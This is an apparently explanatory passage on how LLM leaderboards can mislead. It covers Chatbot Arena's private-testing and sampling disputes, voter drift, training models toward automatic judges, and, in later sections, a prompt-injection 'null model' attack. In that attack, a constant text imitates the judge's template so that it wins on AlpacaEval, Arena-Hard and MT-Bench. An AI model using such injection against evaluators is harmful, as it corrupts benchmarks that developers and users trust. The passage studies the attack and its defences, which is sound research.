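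The main dispute was over the size of the gain in practice. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both can't be right, since testing more versions should increase the gain. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which matches the calculation above for 50 identical versions.

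This part of the gain also fades as new votes come in. If the published model receives another 3,000 votes after its release, averaging them with the old votes halves the inflation. The operators argue that the bias soon becomes negligible.

The researchers tried a small version of the strategy themselves. In March 2025 they submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

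They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. A gain that reflects a real preference would remain if new votes were collected.

Whether that gain counts as a fault depends on what the leaderboard is for. Arena's operators say that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that a lasting improvement in the score has to come from a better model. This defence is reasonable if the leaderboard is meant to predict what voters will like, but weaker if it is meant to compare companies, because the score depends partly on how many attempts each company had. A company with 27 attempts can finish ahead of one whose typical model is better but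 which had only one attempt.

The two sides also disagree about whether companies knew they could test multiple unreleased versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the policy as undisclosed and says only certain companies seem to have been aware of it. Arena replies that its rules for unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many versions as the system has room for. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promises to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple versions, so the earlier policy had probably not made that clear.

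### Unequal sampling and access to data

The Arena also shows some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies tend to have several of them.

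Frequent sampling narrows a model's confidence interval but doesn't raise its score by itself, since the Arena's weighting of votes allows for it. The more serious consequence is that companies with more battles receive more of the visitors' prompts. By the audit's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. ("Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model, and "fully open-source" that the developers also publish how they made it.)

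Arena disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead, saying the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. Adding the paper's separate group for open-weight models brings its figure to 38.6%, close to Arena's, so the two sides mainly disagree about which models to call open.

Private testing adds to the imbalance. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% when it had one version on the site to 19.4% when it had three. A company that runs its own models also sees every prompt the Arena sends to them, while a developer whose models run on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of the data involving its models.

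To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
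| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that Arena data improve a model's results on the Arena without making it better in general. But MMLU is a narrow test of general ability because it includes no open-ended writing. The model could have become more useful in conversation without scoring higher on MMLU.

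Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a language model, not human voters, so the gain is not evidence about the Arena. The objection is fair but awkward, because people from the Arena team built Arena-Hard and advertise its 98.6% correlation with human rankings. Both claims can be true, since a benchmark can rank ordinary models much as voters do and still exaggerate how much a model gains from training on similar prompts.

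Training on past prompts is useful partly because prompts often recur. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The last problem the audit describes is that models disappear from the Arena. The Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found 205 that hardly appeared in battles any more. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. A retired model keeps a score based on the prompts from when it was active, which matters if the prompts change later. In a simulation with four models, the researchers shifted the prompts from one kind of task to another and withdrew one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all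 four models stayed. They designed the models to have opposite strengths, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often. Any long list of models that a developer uses to validate a benchmark will include many old ones, so their scores are worth checking first.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 the leaderboard ranked a Meta model that the public couldn't get. Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta labeled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the Llama 4 Maverick they could download, which gave plainer answers with far fewer emoji.

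LMArena, as the site was then called, published more than 2,000 of the battles. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. AiNews reported that this version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

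The votes were probably genuine, and voters did like the experimental model, but the leaderboard mislabeled it. An automatic benchmark would normally test the downloadable version, so anyone who compared the benchmark's result with the model's second place in the Arena would have blamed the judge for a disagreement caused by testing two different models.

LMArena announced a policy change in the same statement. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants a score listed before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released one. The company must also make the model generally available within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days.

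### The present rules and the company behind them

Arena has adopted some of the changes that *The Leaderboard Illusion* called for. It keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. It marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, and removes the mark once it has enough new votes. At least one model in every battle has to be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models.

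Chatbot Arena hasn't adopted the researchers' first recommendation, which was to publish the score of every version a company tests. They also proposed a fixed limit on how many private versions a company can test at a time, for example three. Under the present rules, companies can test as many versions as the system has room for, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before it has a stable score, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

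Under Arena's rules, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example. The current version omits this example, but Arena may still sample those models more often.

The academic project behind the ranking also became a company in 2025, and promised its users it would stay "neutral, open, and accessible to everyone". It shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in early 2026. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

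Arena's income comes from selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, so Arena has commercial relationships with companies whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that anyone has bought a better rank. Outsiders can check part of the work, because Arena publishes the code that computes the rankings, a fraction of the votes and a log of changes to its methods, but it keeps the rest of the votes private.

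### Do voters become harder to please?

A fixed benchmark always applies the same prompts and instructions, but the people who vote on the Arena may change their standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tested this with 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers used only battles between "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that their developers had promised not to alter and open-weight models with fixed files. If verdicts on the same two frozen models change, the cause must be the voters, the prompts or the site.

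They assumed that voters choose "both are bad" when neither answer meets their standard. These votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The researchers then tried to rule out the other causes one at a time. To test whether the prompts were responsible, they adjusted for language, subject and difficulty, and also looked only at easy questions. To test whether the site was responsible, they used the public history of its software to find periods when the voting page stayed the same, and measured the rise only within those periods. They could also follow individual voters through an identifier derived from the network address.

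| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for prompt language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
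| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Because the rise also appears within the same voter, a changing crowd can't fully explain it. The rise among first votes means that newcomers had higher standards than earlier newcomers, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere. There is strong evidence that something about the voters changed, but it doesn't show whether they wanted more from an answer or noticed more of its flaws. Several people can share a network address, so one apparent voter may be several people. The data also contain no text, so the adjustments may have missed some change in the prompts.

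The order of the models was much more stable. When voters chose one answer over the other in 2024, they chose the stronger model's answer about two thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. This share had fallen by up to 9.4 points during 2023, but the votes from those months were few and covered a small set of early models.

Rising standards are therefore unlikely to reverse a ranking, but they can shrink the rating gaps between models. The paper's own ratings count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that name a winner, and those votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about as much as they did in 2024. The stronger model's win rate then falls from 61.7% to 59.3% and its lead from 83 Arena points to 66, although neither model has changed. A developer who used the older votes to fit a formula for converting benchmark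 scores into Arena ratings would predict too large a gap.

Changes in people's standards are a bigger problem for absolute grades. A judge with fixed instructions can give an answer 8 out of 10 every year, even if people who would have accepted it in 2023 reject it in 2024. MT-Bench's grades can still put models in the right order, but they don't measure whether people would still be satisfied with the answers. Benchmarks that compare two answers avoid most of this problem.

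The drift seems to be common to all models, so it can be corrected. Of 18 frozen models with many votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly change estimated from other models' battles reduced that average to 0.19 points. A leaderboard that keeps a few frozen models in its battles can therefore measure how much its voters' judgments have shifted.

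Arena itself has changed the mix of votes since then by counting converted one-to-one chats. According to Arena's changelog, the prompts in these battles are longer, harder and more often about code. Arena discards the battle if the visitor skips the vote, so every counted vote has a winner, which would tend to widen the gaps between models, while rising standards narrow them. Anyone comparing a benchmark with Arena should use a leaderboard from a single date and be cautious about models that stopped receiving votes long before that date.

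### Who votes, and on what

Arena voters are self-selected, and a small group casts a large share of the votes. In the data up to August 2024, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on frozen pairs. Visitors can vote as often as they like, according to LMArena's help page. Arena reports that the site had grown to more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million total votes by June 2026. More voters reduce random error, but they don't make the sample representative of everyone who uses a chatbot.

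*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes Arena users as skewed towards software developers, who favour puzzles and mathematics. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. The Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes work on long documents. A model could therefore be excellent at summarising long contracts and gain nothing on the leaderboard.

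The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024, while Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024 before falling to 6.2% in January 2025. Arena-Hard v0.1 has only English prompts, so a model that writes poor Russian could lose places on the overall leaderboard without any effect on its Arena-Hard score. The developers of Arena-Hard sensibly used the Arena's English ranking when they announced the benchmark.

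### Can voters check a hard answer?

People usually defend crowd votes by saying they resemble expert opinion. The Arena's 2024 paper found good agreement between the two, as AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* notes. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary requests, where a careful reader can see which answer is more useful.

People who ask about something they don't know often can't tell whether the answer is right. With programming questions they can run the code, but the site doesn't require it. The two votes that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' analysis were both on programming-related requests, one about making Python code installable and the other about project ideas for a student's CV. Both times, the voter preferred a small open-weight model to a recent version of GPT-4. The student may simply have liked the small model's list better. The Python question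 is more likely to have a wrong answer, and the vote doesn't record whether the person tried the code.

More votes average out random mistakes, as more verdicts from a language-model judge would, but they don't correct a shared tendency to trust the answer that sounds more confident or has a longer explanation. Language-model judges can have the same weakness, as GPT-4 did when it accepted wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

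A shared weakness of this kind would do the most damage on hard prompts, which is also where Arena-Hard agrees best with the voters. Some of the 98.6% could therefore arise because the same answers persuade both the voters and the judge. Tests with known answers offer a partial check on the voters. In Feuer and colleagues' small comparison, the Arena's scores agreed only moderately with such tests, though the tests also measure skills that few visitors ask about.

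## How can a model score high without giving better answers?

A developer can train a model to produce answers that the judge scores highly, which may raise its benchmark score far more than it raises the share of people who prefer the model. Someone can also cheat without training, by submitting text that makes the judge misinterpret the comparison. In 2024, researchers did this with a null model, a program that gives the same output to every question, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. The null model was only a demonstration, but training to suit the judge is probably common, and developers may do it unintentionally.

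### A small model that beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) further trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard it rose from 40.8% to 59.1%. The researchers also report that the model ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers, so the automatic judge's preferences may not fully explain such a large lead for a small model.

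The AlpacaEval judge had no direct part in the training. Gemma-2-9B wrote up to five answers to each of a large set of public prompts, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, marked which answers were better. SimPO, the training method, then gives each answer y to a prompt x the reward

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained would write exactly this answer, |y| is the number of tokens and β is a constant. The reward is therefore the average log-probability per token, times β. For each pair, the training tries to reduce

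loss = −log logistic( r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − γ )

where γ is a margin by which the better answer should lead. With β = 10 and γ = 3, suppose the average log-probability is −0.8 for the better answer and −1.0 for the worse one. The rewards are −8 and −10, so the better answer leads by 2, which is less than the margin, and the loss is 1.31. If training widens the lead to 5, the loss falls to 0.13.

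Dividing by the number of tokens keeps the model from drifting towards long answers. Training a Mistral model without this division increased its average AlpacaEval answer from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and lowered its length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. Padding doesn't explain the retrained Gemma model's score, since its answers averaged 1,833 characters, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 1,802.

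The evidence supports the claim about the Arena. Meng and colleagues relied only on automatic scores during development and then submitted their best model to the Arena, so the votes were a real test. By 16 September 2024 the model was in 25th place, compared with 36th for the original Gemma-2-9B. In a copy of the Arena's table from 21 March 2025 on Hugging Face, it has 1216 points after about 10,500 votes, and the original has 1192. The 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 6, so voters preferred the retrained model. No model known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters scores higher in that table, though Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, at 1212, is too close to tell which of the two is better.

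The same table contradicts AlpacaEval on how the model compares with larger ones. The last column below converts each Arena score into the win rate it predicts against AlpacaEval's anchor.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | Arena score, March 2025 | Win rate against the anchor predicted from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B after SimPO | 72.4% | 1216 | 45% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 1256 | 51% |
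| Gemma-2-9B, original | 51.1% | 1192 | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (the anchor) | 50.0% | 1250 | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 1247 | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 1206 | 44% |

A win rate of 72.4% corresponds to a lead of 168 Arena points over the anchor, but Arena voters put the model 34 points behind it. On the same scale, the extra training added 160 points on AlpacaEval and 24 on the Arena. AlpacaEval correctly showed that the training made the model more popular, but it overstated the gain more than sixfold and wrongly ranked the model above GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

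Some of the exaggeration has causes other than SimPO. Judges are more consistent than crowds, so they tend to widen the gaps between models, although this alone can't turn a deficit into a lead. AlpacaEval's instructions may also be easier than what Arena visitors ask, which would help a small model. And the original Gemma-2-9B was already overrated: it scored 51% on AlpacaEval, against 42% predicted from votes. SimPO training increased that discrepancy from 9 percentage points to 27.

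Arena-Hard came closer. It gave the retrained model a win rate of 59.1% against its anchor, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The anchor has 1186 points in the same table, so the retrained model's expected win rate from human votes is 54%. The match is worse on hard prompts. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a table of scores on hard prompts from 16 October 2025, the anchor has 1299 points and the retrained model 1267, which gives an expected win rate of 45%. Style control was the Arena's default by then, so the two comparisons probably differ in that as well as in their prompts.

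In the October table, the gain from training is also only 16 points. By then the model had lost its lead among small models, as expected after a year. Google's newer Gemma 3n E4B had 1312 points.

### Why a score can rise faster than quality

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Suppose a version's score is the sum of Q, which measures how much people like its answers, and B, which measures how much the judge likes them beyond that. If Q and B vary independently and follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_B, a version that scores G points above average has an expected advantage with people of only

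G × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²)

As an invented example, suppose σ_Q is 150 points and σ_B is 40 on a leaderboard of very different models. Then 93% of a lead would be real. Versions of one model differ much less in quality, so σ_Q might be 10 and σ_B 20, and only 20% of a lead would be real. A benchmark can therefore rank a varied list almost perfectly and still be a poor guide for choosing between two training runs. For comparison, about 15% of the retrained Gemma model's AlpacaEval gain carried over to the Arena.

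Training can exploit B more thoroughly than selection does, because each step can move the model further towards whatever the judge scores highly. Training needn't use the judge itself, since a reward model that shares some of the judge's preferences is enough. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with ArmoRM instead of an older reward model, its win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7% on AlpacaEval and from 33.8% to 36.5% on Arena-Hard.

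After they released that version, users complained that it had become worse at tests of specific abilities. The researchers then repeated the training with smaller learning rates, so each step changed the model less. They tested all versions on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
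| Original | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, lowest learning rate | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, slightly higher | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, highest (the released version) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The last step raised the AlpacaEval score by nine points and lowered the mathematics score by almost twenty. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen the model in the bottom row. The two milder versions suggest that some of the gain came with almost no loss in mathematics, so a higher score on a chat benchmark doesn't have to mean a worse model.

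The researchers also tried adding a term to the loss that keeps the model close to the preferred answers in its training data. With this term, the GSM8K score recovered from 55.7% to 64.1% on a slightly different version of the mathematics problems, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Gemma-2-9B had no such trade-off and kept its results in mathematics and general knowledge at every learning rate they tried. They don't know why the two models differ. Neither Arena table lists the retrained Llama model, so we can't tell from Arena votes whether people liked it.

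A gain on one benchmark may not appear on another. The same Llama training that doubled the AlpacaEval win rate barely changed the MT-Bench grade, which went from 8.1 to 8.0 with GPT-4 as the judge. Meng and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench having few questions and grading each answer on its own.

The benchmarks also treat answer length differently. A Mistral model trained with CPO scored 22.6% on Arena-Hard and one trained with SimPO scored 21.0%, but the CPO model's answers were about 50% longer. On AlpacaEval, which controls for length, CPO scored 23.8% and SimPO 32.1%. CPO's narrow lead on Arena-Hard is probably due to length, since the original Arena-Hard doesn't correct for it. A company that reports only one of the three benchmarks can choose the one that favors its model.

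Companies can also tune a model towards human voters, as Meta did with its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In that case people do prefer the model's answers, at least while they are voting. A model tuned towards an automatic judge may get higher scores from that judge without people preferring its answers.

### Training on answers from the judge's own family

Many developers train a small model on answers written by a larger one. If the judge is the larger model or one closely related to it, the small model has already learned to write in a way that the judge scores highly. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes this as a form of contamination.

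A student model learns from training data written by a generator, and a judge scores the student's answers. Preference leakage is the part of that score that comes from a relation between the generator and the judge. The baseline is the score from an unrelated judge that is equally good at recognising quality. If the related judge gives a student 60% and the unrelated judge gives it 52%, leakage accounts for eight percentage points.

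Leakage is harder to notice than a judge's preference for its own company's models, because the student model may come from a different organization. For example, a university's open-weight model trained on GPT-4's answers looks independent of a GPT-4 Turbo judge. Checking whether the judge favors OpenAI's own models wouldn't reveal the leakage, which would remain even if those models were excluded from the leaderboard.

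A developer could estimate the effect by training two copies of the same model, one on answers from family A and the other on answers from family B. A judge from each family then compares the two copies' answers. Suppose the judge from family A prefers the first copy 62% of the time and the judge from family B prefers it 44% of the time. Both judges saw the same answers, so the 18-point difference must come from the judges. It may include a general difference in taste, such as a preference for longer answers, so repeating the test with several pairs of families is better. The average of the two judges' figures, 53%, is a fairer estimate of how the copies compare than either figure alone.

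This works inside a company that controls its own training data, but it is rarely possible on a public leaderboard because developers seldom publish a full account of where their data came from. Even when the connection is known, the student may deserve some of its advantage, because developers use a strong model's answers for their quality and a student can improve by learning from them.

### A constant output that wins

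A cheater doesn't even need a language model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted null models to all three benchmarks. (The lead researcher is Xiaosen Zheng, not the Zheng who led the MT-Bench work.) They assumed that the cheater could query the judge, as any paying customer can, but couldn't see its internal workings or the benchmarks' questions.

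They first used ChatGPT to write 16 persuasive texts that had nothing to do with any question. One was a claim that the response met every criterion for accuracy and relevance, and another was an instruction to the judge to choose it. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, these texts had win rates below 1%, so self-praise alone evidently doesn't earn a high score.

A text that imitates the judge's form did much better. AlpacaEval sends its judge a single form containing the question, the two answers in labelled fields and a request to name the better one. Only headings and punctuation mark where an answer ends, and an answer can contain them too. The text appears to end its own field and then start the form again, with a different question and two empty answers. The new question asks for no output, so the two empty answers look equally correct.

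If the judge mistakes this imitation for the real form, it compares two identical answers. GPT-4 Turbo then tends to pick the first, and the text arranges the labels so that this choice counts as a win for the null model. When the benchmark shows the answers in the other order, the text replaces the opponent's answer instead. The attack is possible because the judge's software combines the form and the answers into one stream of text, and the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Databases have the same weakness when an attacker can type commands into a field meant for a name.

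The researchers wrote this text by hand, and it had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. They then improved it with a random search, which made small changes to a string of tokens in front of the text and kept those that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. They searched for a single string that worked for many instructions from a public dataset, so that the search didn't use the benchmark's own questions. They also adapted the text to each benchmark's format.

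| Entry | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, text written by hand | 59.5% | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, after the search | 76.9% | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified entry before October 2024 | 51.3% | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The null model, which doesn't read the question, led the verified entries on AlpacaEval by 29 points. Its lead is smaller if unverified entries count, the best of which had 78.5% with length control and 77.6% without. On Arena-Hard it tied with the best real model, since their confidence intervals overlap. It also scored an absurd 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, though that score is only roughly comparable with other models' scores because it covers just the first turn and comes from GPT-4 Turbo rather than GPT-4.

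The usual precautions didn't help. The null model scored among the best on Arena-Hard, even though the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and on MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer on its own. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't have helped either, because the researchers built the text without using them.

AlpacaEval's length correction made the result worse. It raised the handwritten text's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8% and the optimised text's from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the text was shorter than most of GPT-4 Turbo's answers and the regression adjusted for brevity as a disadvantage. The null model's text never changes length, so the regression could estimate this effect only from differences in the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Presumably the null model won less often against long answers, and the regression attributed those losses to the difference in length.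 That would be a reasonable inference about a real answer, but this text had no quality that its length could have hidden.

A cheater could also add the text to real answers. When Zheng and colleagues appended it to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the win rate started higher than the null model's and rose above 90% during the search. Such an entry might be more dangerous than a null model, because someone glancing at the beginning of its answers would see nothing odd.

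### Llama 3 as the judge

The handwritten text worked when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge but hardly at all when Llama 3 was. Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval test with two sizes of Llama 3 as the judge and included GPT-3.5 Turbo's ordinary answers for comparison. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Entry | Judge: Llama 3 8B | Judge: Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Null model, text written by hand | 2.9% | 0.4% |
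| Null model, search on other questions | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Null model, search on the benchmark's questions | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ordinary answers | 48.1% | 30.5% |

The researchers suggest that Llama 3 is worse than GPT-4 Turbo at following instructions, and so is less likely to follow those hidden in the text. If so, better judges might be easier to fool. The evidence for this is thin. Like GPT-4 Turbo, the larger Llama model did respond to the text when the answers appeared in one particular order, but it chose the text as the winner even less often than the smaller model did.

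The weaker effect offered no lasting protection. After a search against each judge, the null model won more than 95% of the time with both. Such a search is easy to run on an open-weight judge, because anyone can download the model and query it as often as they like.

When Llama 3 70B was the judge, it preferred an irrelevant text, identical for every prompt, to GPT-4 Turbo's answers almost every time. Yet it had passed the usual test for judges, which measures agreement with people. It agreed with the majority of AlpacaEval's crowd workers 68.8% of the time, almost as often as the original GPT-4 judge and more often than a single person did. Its ranking of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

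### Two defences that failed

The search depends on knowing what the judge's form looks like, so a benchmark could try to block it by keeping the real form secret and publishing only reworded versions. Zheng and colleagues tested this defense with Llama 3 8B as the judge. They had ChatGPT reword AlpacaEval's form in four ways, ran the search on only those versions, and tried the result on the official form. The null model still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%, about three points lower than when the search used the official form, so the reworded versions evidently kept enough of the form's structure for the search to work.

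The other defence was a filter for strange text, based on perplexity. A language model gives every token in a text a probability, p₁ to p_n, given the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p_i )

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random characters. The researchers calculated it with GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, over stretches of 32 tokens, so that a burst of gibberish wouldn't be averaged out in a long text. They set the limit at the highest value in the anchor's answers, so the filter would never reject those.

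The handwritten text passed the filter because it imitates a form with ordinary words in a sensible order. The optimised text begins with a string that looks random, so a filter should be more likely to catch it, and the researchers don't claim that it escapes. But the handwritten text alone scored 76.8%, enough for first place among verified entries. A stricter perplexity limit would catch more cheating texts but also reject some honest answers, since code and rare languages also have high perplexity.

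Looking for identical outputs is a much simpler check, which the paper doesn't report. A null model gives the same answer 805 times on AlpacaEval, and a few lines of code would detect the repetition. The check would stop the null models in the experiment, but not a cheater who varied the text slightly or attached it to real answers. The researchers expect that a determined cheater could use a language model to write less conspicuous texts.

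### Do newer judges still fall for it?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the null-model experiment with judges from 2025 or 2026. The original target, GPT-4 Turbo, is no longer available, and the handwritten text relied on its tendency to pick the first of two equal answers. That text would probably do worse against a judge without this tendency. The underlying weakness is more likely to remain, because a judge still receives the instructions and the answers as one text.

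Recent judges can also fail on very simple inputs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested how often judges would accept ten replies with almost no content as correct. General models including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were susceptible. One reply was only a short phrase announcing a thought process, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it as often as 60% to 90% of the time. Judges that the researchers trained specifically to resist such replies accepted almost none.

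These false acceptances don't mean that an empty reply would do well on AlpacaEval. In that study the judge decided whether a reply was correct, while on AlpacaEval the reply has to beat a full answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and the persuasive texts tested there almost always lost. The study also found that training can make a judge resistant, but the resistant judges were trained on this kind of reply, and an attacker can look for another kind.

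*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a wider range of attacks and concluded that current judges, including a commercial one on Alibaba's PAI platform, remain vulnerable. The judges' resistance varied substantially with the template used for their instructions. A new template can change the structure of the task as well as its wording, which may explain why the template mattered even though the reworded forms failed. Benchmark designers could therefore benefit from testing several templates against known attacks before choosing one.

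Another idea is to use several judges and take a majority vote, which could work against the handwritten text. When each verdict is counted as a full win or loss, the text won 64.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 0.7% with Llama 3 8B and none with Llama 3 70B. To win a majority of the three, it would need at least one of the Llama judges, so it could win at most 0.7% of the time. Finding a text that wins with two judges at once should be harder, but it may well be possible, because the searches against single judges succeeded so easily.

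*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes such a committee as a defence and includes software that tests judges automatically. It also proves a limit on the damage from attacks confined to part of the input:

V ≤ 1 − R

where V is the judge's vulnerability to such attacks and R is a measure of how stable its decisions are. If R is 0.95, V can be at most 0.05. This could help a benchmark's developers compare defences. The guarantee covers only localised attacks, though, and a null model replaces the whole answer.

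### How a nearly perfect ranking can have a cheat in first place

A high correlation with the Arena doesn't rule out any of this. Suppose a benchmark ranks 100 honest models in exactly the Arena's order, and someone then adds a null model. Voters would put it last, in 101st place, but the benchmark puts it first. The null model's position is wrong by 100 places, and each honest model moves down by one. The sum of the squared differences is 100² + 100 × 1² = 10,100, so

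ρ = 1 − (6 × 10,100) / (101 × (101² − 1)) = 1 − 60,600/1,030,200 = 0.94

That equals the correlation first reported for AlpacaEval 2.0's raw win rate. The 101 models make 5,050 pairs, and only the 100 that include the null model are in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is even higher, at 0.96. The benchmark looks excellent by either measure, even though the model it ranks first can't answer questions.

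With m honest models in perfect order and one null model in first place, the formulas simplify to

ρ = 1 − 6/(m + 2) and τ = 1 − 4/(m + 1)

| Honest models | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 38 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 250 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The drop to 0.73 on a list of 20 models would probably make someone look for the cause, but on a long leaderboard the error barely changes the average.

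In practice the correlation wouldn't fall at all, because the lists of models that developers use for validation contain no null models. The correlation measures how well the judge's preferences match people's on the kinds of answers that ordinary chat models write. A cheating text is unlike those answers, and its maker chose it because the judge gets it wrong.

Adding one known null model to the validation list wouldn't show that a benchmark resists cheating either. A judge that rejects that model's text may still accept another, as Llama 3 did after the search. Testing against cheating requires someone to keep looking for new texts that fool the judge. For an entry already on the leaderboard, reading a few complete answers would expose a null model, but not a model tuned to the judge's preferences, because its answers look normal.
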